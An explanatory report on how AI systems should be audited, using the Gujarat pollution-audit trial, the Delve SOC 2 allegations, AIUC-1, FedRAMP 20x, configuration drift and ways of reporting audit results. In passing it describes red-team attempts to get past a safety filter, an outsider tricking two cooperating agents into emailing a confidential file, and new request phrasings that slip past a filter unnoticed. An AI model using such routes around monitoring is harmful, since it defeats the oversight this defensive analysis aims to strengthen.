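Since 1996, Gujarat had required highly polluting plants to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor visited in three seasons, measured pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and reported to the plant and the regulator. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees per audit on average, but the researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the trial, cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the readings they reported.

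The trial covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. About half stayed in the ordinary system. For the rest, the researchers changed four things:

1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
2. They paid the auditor from a central pool, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees in the first year.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to retake a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
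4. In the second year, the auditor's pay depended on accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The researchers scored the accuracy of each auditor's reading by subtracting the recheck reading from it and dividing the result by the standard deviation of the rechecks. If the standard deviation for a pollutant was 50 units, an auditor who reported 140 where the recheck found 190 would score −1. The researchers then averaged the scores across pollutants.

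Near the end of the second year, the colleges also rechecked some plants in the ordinary system, without warning the auditors. In 29% of those audits, the auditor had falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 23 percentage points less likely to report falsely, a reduction of about 80%.

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. The same firm reported more truthfully under the new system, so the improvement didn't come only from attracting more honest firms. The new system paid about 21,000 rupees more per audit, but an auditor who had previously skipped the measurements would have had to spend about 26,000 more to do them, so the higher fee alone didn't make honesty more profitable.

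Plants under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower, with the largest reductions at the dirtiest plants. Duflo and colleagues think these plants expected the regulator to receive accurate reports. The regulator saved its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit, and could close a plant or have its electricity cut off.

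The trial provides unusually strong evidence because it assigned plants to the new system at random. But the researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the trial can't show how much each change contributed. Some non-experimental evidence suggests that paying auditors for accuracy helped in the second year. The 29% figure is also less general than it looks, because the researchers prioritized rechecking ordinary plants whose auditors also worked under the new system.

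### What carries over to AI audits

Most companies that want a SOC 2 report or an AI agent certificate choose and pay their own auditor, which creates the same conflict of interest. These markets resemble Gujarat's more than the market for audits of frontier developers does, because they have many clients and competing auditors, and the work is similar enough across clients for an outsider to compare.

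Rechecks carry over well to controls that an assessor can test the same way twice. If South's auditor reports that the system refused to export a dummy file with only one approval, a second assessor can repeat the test the following week. South may have changed the system in the meantime, so if the results differ, the second assessor should check the record of changes before blaming the first.

Adversarial tests are harder to recheck. If a second team finds a way past North's filter that the first team missed, the second team may only have been more skilful or luckier. A fairer recheck would rerun a sample of the first team's recorded attempts on the same version of the system and grade the answers again. This could catch invented results and lenient grading, but it wouldn't show whether the first team searched hard enough.

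The number of clients also affects an auditor's chance of having a false result rechecked. A Gujarati audit team could cover up to 15 plants a year. If it falsified one reading at each of 15 plants, and each false reading had an independent 20% chance of being rechecked, there would be a 96% chance that at least one was rechecked. For an auditor of one frontier developer who falsified a single result, the chance would be only 20%. Because there are so few frontier developers, it would make more sense to recheck part of every audit.

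Random assignment also needs enough qualified auditors. In Gujarat, more auditors volunteered than the trial could use. Far fewer organisations can judge whether a model's answers would help someone grow a pathogen, and a developer has good reason to worry about giving a randomly chosen one access to its model weights. As a compromise, an outside body could approve several auditors for their competence and security, then draw one at random. The developer couldn't choose the auditor, but could object to one for a stated reason, such as work for a competitor.

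The effect on pollution is the least certain to carry over to AI audits. Gujarat's plants had reason to fear an accurate report because the regulator could shut them down. Many AI audit reports go to customers, who can refuse to buy but usually cannot stop a developer from running its system. If nobody acts on the findings, better incentives could make AI audits more truthful without making the systems safer.

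### The Delve case

The start-up Delve sells software to help companies prepare for SOC 2 and similar audits. The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) reports that Delve quickly reached a $300 million valuation and won a place at Y Combinator, a start-up accelerator.

In March 2026, DeepDelver, an anonymous writer who claimed to work for one of Delve's clients, accused the company of fraud. In *Delve*, DeepDelver (2026) alleged that the company gave clients invented evidence, including minutes of board meetings that never happened. It also alleged that Delve wrote the auditors' conclusions and that audit firms signed them without proper checks. DeepDelver relied on the experience of several clients and on a leaked spreadsheet that gave access to hundreds of audit reports.

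IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) claims that 493 of the 494 leaked SOC 2 reports contained nearly identical boilerplate, with the same grammatical errors. It also claims that all 259 Type 2 reports, which are supposed to cover how controls operated over a period, had word-for-word identical auditor conclusions.

Delve denies the accusations. "We have never signed an audit report," it wrote in a blog post quoted by Infinity Compliance (2026). It says that independent auditors give the final opinions, that customers can choose their auditors, and that what critics call invented evidence consists of standard templates. Much of the allegation could be true even if Delve signed no reports, because it could still have drafted conclusions for auditors who didn't test them.

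| Claim | Standing as of early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Y Combinator dropped Delve | Reported by The Tech |
| A lawsuit over a data breach names Delve | Reported by Business Insider; the suit's claims are unproven |
| 493 of 494 leaked reports were nearly identical | Alleged from leaked files; no court or professional body appears to have confirmed it |
| Delve supplied invented evidence and wrote auditors' conclusions | Alleged by DeepDelver; denied by Delve |
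| Audit firms signed reports without testing the controls | Alleged by DeepDelver; no public ruling or disciplinary finding appears to have settled it |

Identical wording in audit reports doesn't prove fraud, because accountants use standard language for good reasons and a shared typing error may show only that the reports came from one template. Identical findings of fact are more worrying. WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker*, a blog post from a company that sells whistleblowing software, reports that all 259 Type 2 reports contained the same garbled sentence about there being no security incidents. If each company independently had a 5% chance of an incident to report, the chance that all 259 had none would be less than one in 500,000. If each had a 1% chance, it would be about 7%. The repeated sentence is therefore strong evidence that it was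 copied without checking only if incidents are reasonably common among such companies.

Infinity Compliance describes the leaked files as drafts. If they were, the auditors could still have tested the controls and corrected the text before signing. To settle this, an investigator would have to compare the drafts with the signed reports and check the auditors' own test records.

DeepDelver alleges that Delve cut its price to $6,000 for SOC 2, ISO 27001 certification and a 200-hour penetration test, in which specialists try to break into a system. Even if the whole fee went to the testers, they would earn only $30 an hour. The pricing resembles that in Gujarat, where audits often cost less than the measurements they required. Buyers can notice a very low price without access to the auditor's files, though it doesn't prove that nobody did the work.

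DeepDelver also admits that their own company adopted security policies it knew were inaccurate, because it had no time to rewrite them. Companies often buy a SOC 2 report to win a contract, and a fast report with no findings serves that purpose best. Such clients have little reason to complain that the audit was too easy.

*Mercor hit with 5 contractor lawsuits in a week over data breach* (Newsham and Rollet, Business Insider, April 2026) describes suits by contractors against Mercor, which provides people to help train AI models. One of the five also seeks to hold Delve liable, along with LiteLLM, whose compromised software affected Mercor. According to WeMoral, a class action naming Delve was filed in a federal court in California on April 21. No ruling, settlement or criminal charge against Delve appears to have followed by early December. Even if a court found that an audit was worthless,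 the plaintiffs might still have to show that a proper one would have prevented the breach.

The accounting profession has responded with guidance on the wider problem. In Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know*, AICPA vice president Amy Pawlicki described technology vendors "allegedly promising clean opinions" and drafting boilerplate reports for accountants who had done none of the work. She said that licensed accountants who sign such reports should expect their peer reviewers to find deficiencies, and that unlicensed people who sign them as accountants break state law. She also said that most companies hire credible firms for SOC work, but gave no figures.

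Much of the AICPA's concern is about the software platform between the auditor and the client. Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of "Fast and Easy" Threaten SOC Credibility* warns accountants that their independence is in question if they accept referrals from a platform that promises favourable outcomes, or agree to unrealistic deadlines. A platform that sends an auditor 200 clients a year has more power over that auditor than any one client does. The AICPA's ethics staff also advise accountants to examine contract terms that let the platform control their access to evidence or limit what they can say about deficiencies.

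### AIUC's several roles

AIUC writes the AIUC-1 standard, accredits the auditors, and tests, certifies and insures AI agents. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Lenny Zeltser cites the critic Zack Korman's argument that this creates a conflict of interest at every step. If the standard were strict or the tests difficult, AIUC could lose customers for both certificates and insurance. The company seeking the certificate also chooses its own auditor, which is a common conflict of interest in auditing.

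Zeltser compares the arrangement to credit ratings, where companies usually pay the agencies that rate their debt. He notes that this payment model contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Duflo and colleagues cite two studies consistent with this. Griffin and Tang found that one agency's internal surveillance team judged certain complex investments more accurately than its ratings team, which was closer to the business side. Strobl and Xia compared an agency paid by the companies it rated with one paid by investors, and found that the two agencies' ratings differed more where the company-paid agency probably had more business at stake.

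AIUC's founders reply that the insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because losses on certified agents would directly cost AIUC money. This argument is somewhat persuasive, since rating agencies did not insure the debt they rated, but its strength depends on the sums involved.

Suppose AIUC would earn $50,000 a year from certifying and insuring an agent with a serious weakness. If the weakness adds a 1% chance of a $2 million claim, the expected extra loss is $20,000, and AIUC still profits from certifying the agent. If it adds a 5% chance, the expected loss is $100,000, and AIUC should insist on a repair. But insurers often transfer part of their risk to other insurers. If AIUC transferred 80% of the loss, its own share would be $20,000, and it would again profit from certifying the agent. Buyers should therefore ask how much of each loss AIUC would bear.

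Insurance also gives AIUC a reason to care about the losses it covers, which may differ from the harms that worry the public. If a policy pays at most $2 million, AIUC has no financial stake in the damage beyond that. If a company buys the certificate without the insurance, AIUC pays no claims for that agent, though its reputation could still suffer.

AIUC could reduce these conflicts without giving up insurance. It could have an outside body accredit the auditors, as happens with ISO/IEC 42001 certification, and publish how often certified agents lead to claims. If agents that barely passed caused many more losses than other certified agents, buyers would have evidence that the standard was too lenient.

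### Who should pay the auditor

The trial and the studies of credit ratings suggest that it matters who pays the auditor, but the alternatives all have problems.

| Who pays | What the auditor has reason to do | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The auditee | Keep the client happy | Frequent false reports in Gujarat's ordinary system; studies of credit ratings |
| The people who rely on the audit | Find what they care about | The comparison of two rating agencies, which was not an experiment |
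| A common pool, with an outside body assigning the auditor | Satisfy whoever runs the pool | The Gujarat trial, as part of a package |
| An insurer | Prevent losses that the insurer would have to cover | No published results for AI agents appear to exist |

When customers pay for the audit, each may wait for another to commission it. A common pool avoids this if every company has to contribute, but someone must have the authority to collect the money. The people who run the pool must also be independent of the companies being audited. If North and South sat on the board that set auditors' fees and chose who remained on the list, auditors would still have reason to please them.

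A pool doesn't work well by itself. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of their package support one another. Auditors who are paid more can still take bribes if nobody rechecks their work, and even with rechecks, they have a reason to build a reputation for leniency unless they are assigned at random. If auditors must take whichever client they get, at a fee that doesn't cover their costs, they are likely to skip some of the work.

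### Checking the auditors

Gujarat's ordinary audit system already had a form of the two most familiar remedies, accreditation and rotation. The regulator certified auditors, required each team to requalify every two years, and could remove those who filed false reports. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Despite these rules, auditors frequently reported false results.

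This shows that accreditation and rotation together were not enough to prevent poor auditing. They may still have helped, but every plant was subject to them, so there was no group without them for comparison. Accreditation can keep out people who lack the skill to audit, but it does little about skilled auditors who have reason not to do the job properly. Rotation limits how close an auditor can get to one client, but the client still chooses and pays the next one.

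Accounting firms also check each other through peer review. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026) reports that the AICPA told reviewers in May 2026 that examining a single SOC 2 file is often not enough. If a firm's timelines look unreasonable or there are other warning signs, reviewers may select about five files from different partners and compare them with each other and with earlier reports. If the risk assessments, sample sizes and tests are identical, reviewers could conclude that the work doesn't conform to professional standards. The firm may then have to change how it manages quality or pay an outsider to review completed work.

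Having peer reviewers compare several files is a sensible response to the kind of copying alleged in the Delve case, which nobody could detect from one file. Suppose a large firm uses the same copied tests in half of its reports. Five randomly chosen files would include at least two copies 81% of the time, but only 8% of the time if the firm used those tests in a tenth of its reports. Peer reviewers should therefore be much better at catching firms that copy routinely than firms that copy occasionally.

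The AICPA's official peer review guidance (2026) includes advice for firms on selecting their own reviewers, so a firm under review has some of the same influence over its reviewer that auditees have over auditors. Lema AI's *The Gap in AICPA Peer Review for New CPA Firms* also points out that a new firm can enrol in the programme and sell reports before anyone has reviewed its work.

The AICPA also has a specialist review the peer reviewer's conclusions about a particular engagement. A Journal of Accountancy article by an AICPA technical director says this improves the performance of both firms and reviewers. It gives no figures, so a reader can't tell how large the improvement was or what else might have caused it.

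Auditors have less influence over how their work is judged when a separate body inspects it. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 gave the PCAOB powers to investigate and fine public-company auditors. PCAOB inspectors examine how a firm carried out selected audits, and one of the main things they check is whether it obtained enough suitable evidence for its opinion. Journal of Accountancy reports that inspectors found significantly fewer failures to obtain such evidence in 2025 than in 2024.

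The fall is encouraging, but a year-to-year change is weak evidence that inspection improves audits. Auditors may have improved for other reasons, and inspectors may have chosen easier cases or applied a milder standard. The PCAOB often selects audits because they look risky, so its deficiency rate can't represent all audits. The board is forming a council to modernise its inspections, according to Journal of Accountancy, and any change in method could make later rates harder to compare with earlier ones.

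An inspector who reads an auditor's file can see whether the auditor planned enough tests and drew reasonable conclusions from the recorded results, but could miss a well-made false record. The Gujarat rechecks were better at detecting false records because the colleges went back to the plants and took new readings. Inspectors of AI audits should do some of both, for example by reading the whole file on South's dual authorization and repeating a few of its tests on the live system.

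None of these remedies has evidence from AI audits comparable to the Gujarat trial, but the SOC 2 market would be a practical place to gather it. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Rubbinaccio, 2026) identified 261 firms that perform SOC 2 audits, so random assignment wouldn't depend on two or three specialists. A certification scheme could assign auditors to a random half of its new clients and let the rest choose their own. Outsiders could then repeat a sample of the tests in both groups to estimate how often assigned and client-chosen auditors had marked a broken control as working.

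## Which system and which period a result covers

Even an honest auditor's result applies only to the system the auditor examined, with the settings it had at the time. "North's filter blocks 95% of harmful answers" omits the date, the versions and the settings. A fuller statement is "On March 10, version 4 of North's filter, with its threshold at 0.70, blocked 190 of 200 harmful answers from version 7 of the main model." Someone who reads this in December can check whether North still uses those versions and that threshold.

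The scope of an assessment is the set of systems, controls and sites that its conclusion covers. The company being assessed often has a lot of influence over it. AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", as Lenny Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, so the company decides what counts as an agent and which one to certify. Zeltser advises buyers to find out which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered. A certificate for a company's customer-service agent is no evidence about its hiring agent, even if both run on the same model.

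Results also differ in the time they cover. Point-in-time evidence, such as a test run on March 10, describes one moment. Period evidence describes a longer stretch. For example, a SOC 2 Type 2 report might cover January to June, in which case it provides no evidence about July.

### How a correct result can mislead

Brundage and colleagues describe several forms of the "abstraction error", the mistake of treating a result about one part as a result about the whole.

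An auditor might test a model instead of the deployed system. The responses customers receive also depend on the filters, the tools, the developer's instructions to the model, and the routing, which determines which of several models gets each request. Suppose North's main model gives harmful answers to 0.5% of dangerous requests, but at busy times North sends some requests to a cheaper model that gives harmful answers to 3%. If the cheaper model handles a fifth of the dangerous requests, the system's true rate is 1%, twice the rate an auditor would find by testing only the main model.

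A system can also be unsafe even when each of its parts is safe on its own. Suppose South has one agent that reads confidential files but can't contact anyone outside, and another that emails customers but can't open the files. Each passes its own test, but if South then lets the two exchange messages, an outsider might trick them into emailing a confidential file. Conversely, a model that behaves badly in isolation may pose little risk inside a system with strong controls.

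A company may protect its public product well but its model weights badly. If someone stole the weights, excellent results for the product's filter would be irrelevant. Brundage and colleagues report that at least two frontier AI companies have had research-related intellectual property stolen.

They conclude that auditors should look at the company as a whole, which is why the AI Assurance Levels apply to companies. That seems right for a regulator or an insurer, but a shop buying one chatbot mostly needs a result about that chatbot in the configuration the shop will use.

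### Configuration drift

Configuration drift happens when a system's settings or parts change after testing. Suppose that in June, customers complain that North's filter blocks too many harmless answers, so engineers raise the danger threshold from 0.70 to 0.80. Of the 190 harmful answers that the filter blocked in March, 40 scored between the two thresholds. The filter would now miss those 40 as well as the ten it missed in March, raising its miss rate from 5% to 25%. The March result still holds for the March configuration, but North can no longer use it to claim that the filter blocks 95% of harmful answers.

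North can calculate the new rate without another test if the assessor kept the score of every answer. This wouldn't work if North had replaced the main model, because the new model might word its harmful answers differently, and the filter has never scored those answers.

A new tool can also invalidate a result. Suppose an agent that can only look up orders passes a test for unauthorised payments, and North then gives it a tool for issuing refunds. The agent had no way to pay anyone during the test, so passing it is not evidence of how the agent will handle refunds.

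Companies that rent a model from a provider may not know it has changed. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, asked four models in September 2025 how much to invest in a start-up, varying only the founder's gender, origin and university. A year later, only one of the four was still available in the same way and under the same name. Providers had retired two, and a hosting service had withdrawn a third from the type of access Facchini used.

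The remaining model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, behaved differently. In 2025 it gave founders with French names 0.30 standard deviations more than founders with White American names, and in 2026 that gap was gone. Taken together, the changes in the nine effects Facchini measured were larger than chance would easily explain (p = 0.005), although no single effect passed the strictest test. A third run, five weeks after the second, showed no detectable further change, which makes random variation a less likely explanation. Facchini couldn't tell whether OpenAI had changed the model itself or only how it ran.

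Some of the 2025 findings did last. Every model favoured founders from elite universities in every run on the original pitch. But DeepSeek's older model favoured them mainly by giving them more money, and its successor mainly by funding them more often. Among funded founders, the gap in the amount given fell from about €30,000 to €9,000, while the gap in the share of founders funded rose from 7 to 33 percentage points. Someone who monitored only the amounts would have thought the bias was shrinking.

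New York City lets employers rely on a bias audit of a hiring tool for up to a year. AI providers' stated notice periods for retiring a model range from none to six months. In both cases where Facchini could compare policy with practice, the provider gave three months instead of six. A model's name also does not reliably identify the system in use. Since October 8, 2026, Google has sent requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. In July, Anthropic redeployed Fable 5 with the same weights and a new safety filter.

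### Keeping results current

There are four main ways to deal with such changes.

| Method | When the result comes into question | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed renewal | On a set date | A change can go unexamined until then |
| Retest after specified changes | When a listed change happens | Someone has to notice the change and classify it correctly |
| Continuous automated checks | Whenever a check fails | A program can check only what it can query |
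| Lapse | When a stated assumption stops being true | Strict assumptions fail constantly, and loose ones hardly ever |

Fixed renewal is simple but slow to catch harmful changes. If a harmful change is equally likely on any day, it will go unexamined for an average of six months under annual renewal, about six weeks under AIUC-1's quarterly retests, and a day and a half under a program that runs every three days, provided that the test or program can detect the change.

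Retesting is most useful after a system changes. *AI Assurance* (2026), a testing strategy for businesses, recommends an automatic evaluation after every change to the code, the model version or the prompt. This is practical for tests that take minutes, but few developers could afford to bring back biosecurity specialists after every change to a prompt.

Under a retest rule, North's filter may keep the status "met" for months if North misses a retest, whereas under a lapse rule the status becomes "unknown" as soon as the assumption fails, even if nobody acts. Brundage and colleagues want each certificate to state the model version, safety configuration and form of deployment it depends on, and which changes would require a new evaluation. They acknowledge that nobody has agreed on how large a change must be to require one. If a certificate lapsed after every small patch, customers would soon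 stop paying attention to lapses.

Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, proposes a compromise, which nobody has yet tested in practice. Each piece of evidence comes with a list of the components it depends on and how strongly. The effect of a change then depends on its size:

| Evidence depends on the component | Patch | Minor change | Major change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critically | Review | Retest | Invalid |
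| To some extent | No effect | Review | Retest |
| Slightly | No effect | No effect | Review |

If North installed a major new model, its filter result would become invalid because it depends critically on the model, but its evidence about dual authorization would still hold. Retesting only what a change affects takes much less work than repeating everything, but the developer has to list the dependencies honestly. Srivastava partly deals with this by requiring a retest after any change larger than a patch if the list is blank. The table also doesn't add up small changes, so twenty patches could transform a system without triggering a retest. Srivastava lets each organisation set its own limit on these.

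### How FedRAMP 20x does it

FedRAMP certifies cloud services for US government agencies. Its newer route to certification, 20x, relies heavily on continuous automated checks. FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026) announced in June that 20x was no longer a pilot. The route has four classes, A to D, with the strictest rules for D. Applications for Classes B and C opened on August 31, but Class D is still in pilot.

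Under FedRAMP's *20x Class A Related Rules* (2026), a provider's scope has to include everything likely to handle federal customers' data or affect that data's confidentiality, integrity or availability, even the provider's weakest systems. The provider then works towards the security outcomes listed in FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026), such as managing the configuration of its machines automatically and continually reviewing it for drift.

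FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Detection and Response* (2026) sets the intervals for checks. These intervals become mandatory on December 7, 2026, with a grace period until March 7, 2027. FedRAMP's certification rules (2026) add requirements for automation and past results.

| Requirement | Class B | Class C |
|---|---|---|
| Provider checks machine-based resources | Every 7 days | Every 3 days |
| Provider checks other resources, such as procedures | Every 3 months | Every 3 months |
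| Provider looks for weaknesses in resources likely to drift | Monthly (recommended) | Every 14 days (recommended) |
| Automated methods for each indicator | At least 1 (recommended) | At least 2 |
| History of results | Recommended | At least 6 months |
| Independent assessment of every indicator | Yearly | Yearly |

Evidence also has a maximum age when a provider applies. The provider must have checked its application package within the previous seven days, and for Classes B and C the independent assessment must be no more than three months old. If the assessment is older than that but not older than nine months, an assessor can review what has changed since then instead of repeating the full assessment. If the written description of a control goes out of date, the provider must treat this as a vulnerability and fix it. This is a good rule because companies otherwise have little reason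 to correct a description that makes them look better than they are.

FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026) sorts changes to a service into several categories. Routine patches need no notice. The provider tells customers about an "adaptive" change within ten business days after finishing it. It tells them about a "transformative" change at least 30 business days before starting, again at least ten days before, and again afterwards. A move to a different class requires a new assessment. Adding a model to an approved AI service is adaptive if it doesn't expose federal data to new services. A new AI feature that trains on such data is transformative.

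These categories suit data protection, but they would be too lenient for North's pathogen filter. A new main model could make the filter's test result obsolete without moving any customer data, and customers might not hear about the change until two weeks later.

### What automated checks miss

A program can check every minute whether North's filter is on, but it can't easily check whether the people who sign release reviews have read the results. If North's managers judge safety by a dashboard, they may neglect whatever the dashboard doesn't include. Brundage and colleagues worry that auditors examine what is "most legible" rather than what matters most for risk.

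The objection applies to FedRAMP's own list of indicators. A program can query how a provider restricts network traffic, but it can't directly query whether executives support the provider's security goals, which is another indicator. Since Class C providers need at least two automated methods for every indicator, some may measure executive support by counting the meetings that executives attend.

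Defenders of automated checks reply that the checks should trigger deeper assessments, not replace them. Brundage and colleagues suggest automated monitoring for settings and model behaviour, reviews after events such as releases and incidents, and deep assessments once or twice a year for slow-moving matters such as safety culture. FedRAMP also combines methods. Its *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026) requires the yearly assessors to examine the measures themselves, not just documents or screenshots. A provider that uses a firewall, for example, has to supply evidence that the rules are in place and that they block traffic.

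I think this reply is mostly right, but a check can trigger an assessment only if the problem affects something the check measures. If users find a new way to phrase dangerous requests, North's filter may miss more of them while every automated check still passes. North therefore also needs some deep assessments on fixed dates.

### Reporting age and coverage

The age of evidence is the time since someone collected it or, for period evidence, since the period ended. A company should report it separately for each claim about a control. On December 1, North's evidence about its filter might look like this:

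| Claim | Latest evidence | Age | Relevant change since then |
|---|---|---|---|
| The filter is on | Automated check on November 30 | 1 day | None |
| It ran reliably | Logs from January to June | 154 days | None known |
| It blocks 95% of harmful answers | Test on March 10 | 266 days | Threshold raised in June |

If North reported only its latest evidence, the filter's evidence would seem to be one day old. Frequent simple checks can make an outdated test look current.

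Coverage is the share of the relevant systems, cases or time that the evidence describes. Suppose North runs eight AI systems and an auditor tests the two that produce 90% of the answers customers receive. Coverage is 25% by system and 90% by answer. Both figures are correct, but a reader couldn't tell from either that one of the untested systems is a research version that has no safeguards and serves no customers. A coverage figure should therefore come with a list of what the auditor left out.

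A company can also combine age and change in one measure, the share of controls with current evidence. A control counts if its evidence is no older than the maximum age set for it and the company has retested it after any relevant change. If seven of North's ten critical controls qualify, the rate is 70%, even if all ten have the status "met". North could raise this rate just by extending the maximum age from three months to two years, so it should publish the age limits next to the rate.

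## Combining results and reporting them

A thorough assessment of North would produce a hundred statuses, several miss rates, a sampling result with its interval, and a date for every piece of evidence. A bank choosing between suppliers can't read all of that for each one, so someone has to condense it. The results can be combined into a single score or reported as a profile, which shows several measures side by side. They can also be presented in a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, with the evidence for each step.

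### One score, a profile or a safety case

A single score is the easiest to use. Buyers can rank suppliers by it, and the US Defense Department can set a pass mark for its contractors. But a score doesn't show which controls failed, and it lets minor successes make up for a critical failure. It also presents North's self-declared 95% and South's verified 79% as the same kind of number.

A profile reports critical failures, the weighted score, the verified share, and the age and coverage of the evidence separately, so it often produces no winner. If two companies were equally likely to lead on each of five unrelated measures, one of them would lead on all five only 6% of the time. Readers have to decide which measures matter for their purpose, and a company can advertise whichever measure it does best on. A profile can also hide connections between results. North might report one untested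 system and one missing control without mentioning that the untested system is the one that needs the control.

A safety case makes such connections explicit. Suppose North argues that customers are very unlikely to get usable pathogen instructions from its services. The argument might have four steps:

1. The main model refuses nearly all dangerous requests.
2. The filter blocks most of the harmful answers that remain.
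3. Every answer passes through the filter.
4. North suspends the accounts of people who keep trying.

A reviewer who examines step 3 might find that North's overnight batch service bypasses the filter. North's score and profile might not show this, because the filter exists and works wherever North has installed it.

Engineers have long written safety cases for nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms, but the method has drawbacks. Developers argue their cases in different ways, so buyers can't easily compare them. The company usually writes its own case and has an incentive to look for supporting evidence. A long argument can also seem stronger than it is. If the conclusion needs all four steps and each is 90% likely, the chance that all four hold is only 66% if they are independent, and between 60% and 90% otherwise. Checking the four steps also wouldn't reveal one that North left out,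 such as the claim that nobody can steal the model weights.

A buyer can combine these forms. A safety case is worth the effort for the few dangers that could rule a system out, and a profile is enough for the rest. Single scores are best kept for sorting large numbers of low-risk suppliers.

### Multiplying a score by "confidence"

One shortcut is to multiply the weighted score by a factor for evidence quality. If self-declared statuses get a factor of 0.5 and verified ones get 0.9, North's score falls from 95% to 47.5% and South's from 79% to 71%.

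It is hard to say what North's 47.5% measures, because a company with a weighted score of 50% and a factor of 0.95 would get the same result. That company needs to repair its controls, while North needs someone to check them. The factors are also arbitrary, and raising North's to 0.8 would give it 76% and put it ahead of South. The 95% confidence of an audit sample can't serve as the factor either, because it describes how often the sampling method gives a wrong answer.

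The product does have a clear meaning if the factor is an estimated probability that a control marked as met really is met. The result is then the expected weighted score:

expected score = (w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + ... + wₙpₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + ... + wₙ)

Here *w* is a control's weight and *p* is the probability that the company meets it. In the random recheck, the auditor upheld 24 of 30 of North's declared passes, so the simplest estimate is 80% of 95%, or 76%. This assumes that North's passes are equally reliable at every level of severity. Suppose the recheck gave these results:

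| Group | Passes declared | Upheld in the recheck | Estimated met | Estimated points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 10 | 3 of 3 | 10 | 50 of 50 |
| Important | 30 | 8 of 10 | 24 | 72 of 90 |
| Minor | 50 | 13 of 17 | 38 | 38 of 60 |
| All | 90 | 24 of 30 | 72 | 160 of 200 (80%) |

The estimate is now 80%, but 50 of its 160 points depend on a sample of three critical controls. Five of the seven critical controls outside the sample could still be unmet, in which case the score would be about 68%.

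When nobody has measured how often controls declared to pass actually do, it is better to report the score and the quality of the evidence separately, as the Defense Department did with its contractors' scores.

### The four audit opinions

Accountants summarize their results in an opinion, and a SOC 2 Type 2 report includes the details too. AICPA's *Illustrative SOC 2® Report with Illustrative System Description* (2023) contains management's assertion, a description of the system, the accountant's report, and the tests of controls with their results.

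An unqualified, or "clean", opinion means that, in all material respects, the description is fair and the controls were suitably designed and worked. In a qualified opinion, the accountant reaches the same conclusion "except for" stated problems, the wording PCAOB's *AS 3105* uses for financial statements. An adverse opinion means that the subject fails as a whole. In a disclaimer, the accountant gives no opinion.

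The choice depends on whether the accountant has enough evidence and how far the problem spreads. The rules of AUASB, the Australian standard setter, work like this:

| | Material but not pervasive | Material and pervasive |
|---|---|---|
| The auditor has evidence of a problem | Qualified | Adverse |
| The auditor can't get enough evidence to rule one out | Qualified | Disclaimer |

Under IRBA's *ISA 705 (Revised), Modifications to the Opinion in the Independent Auditor's Report*, a problem is pervasive if it isn't confined to particular items, if it is confined to items that make up a substantial proportion of the whole, or if it concerns disclosures that readers need in order to understand the rest. These criteria come from financial auditing, and applying them to controls takes judgement. The Cloud Security Alliance gives the example of software developers who can change a live system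 without anyone detecting the change in time. If another control would have caught the change, the accountant might list the gap and still give a clean opinion.

Illinois's Department of Innovation and Technology, which runs computer systems for other state agencies, has received both adverse and qualified audit opinions. The Illinois Office of the Auditor General's *Information Technology Hosting Services* explains the adverse opinion of August 2022. The department's description of its system contained errors, and it had documented some controls so poorly that the auditors couldn't judge their design. It also didn't provide complete lists of incidents, lost laptops and software changes, so the auditors couldn't test the related controls.

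By 2025 the opinion on the same hosting service had improved to qualified. The Illinois Office of the Auditor General's *Department of Innovation and Technology Information Technology Hosting Services System* (2025) lists the remaining problems. For example, two of 34 people who had left kept their access too long, and the department couldn't produce completed badge-removal forms for seven of 46.

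An opinion applies to one system, not the whole organisation. For the same year, the Auditor General's *Department of Innovation and Technology Enterprise Resource Planning System* (2025) reported no material findings. For a third system, which provides shared services, the Illinois Office of the Auditor General (2025) reported a qualified opinion because of weaknesses in the design of controls.

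### A clean opinion with four exceptions

SOC 2 reports list deviations as "exceptions". In *What Is an Unqualified Opinion Versus Other Report Opinions?*, the audit firm Linford & Co calls it "quite common" for an unqualified opinion to come with exceptions.

QuesTek's *System and Organization Controls Report* (2026) is a striking case. QuesTek sells software for designing materials, and its accountant, Insight Assurance, gave an unqualified opinion for the year to February 2026. The report lists these exceptions:

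| Control | Exception |
|---|---|
| Fix serious vulnerabilities by a set deadline | Late for 917 of 932 high-severity and 45 of 46 critical ones |
| Remove leavers' system access in time | Late for 2 of 4 leavers sampled |
| Remove leavers' access to infrastructure and code tools within one business day | Late for 2 of 4 leavers sampled |
| Enforce the password policy | Not enforced on 1 of 6 high-risk systems |

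QuesTek fixed only 16 of 978 serious vulnerabilities on time. The accountant's opinion can still be clean because it concerns whether the controls together gave reasonable assurance that QuesTek kept its security commitments, not whether each control worked every time. The accountant could reason that a firewall and threat detection limited the danger from late fixes. A customer who stores valuable designs on the platform could reasonably disagree, and can do so only because the report includes the exceptions.

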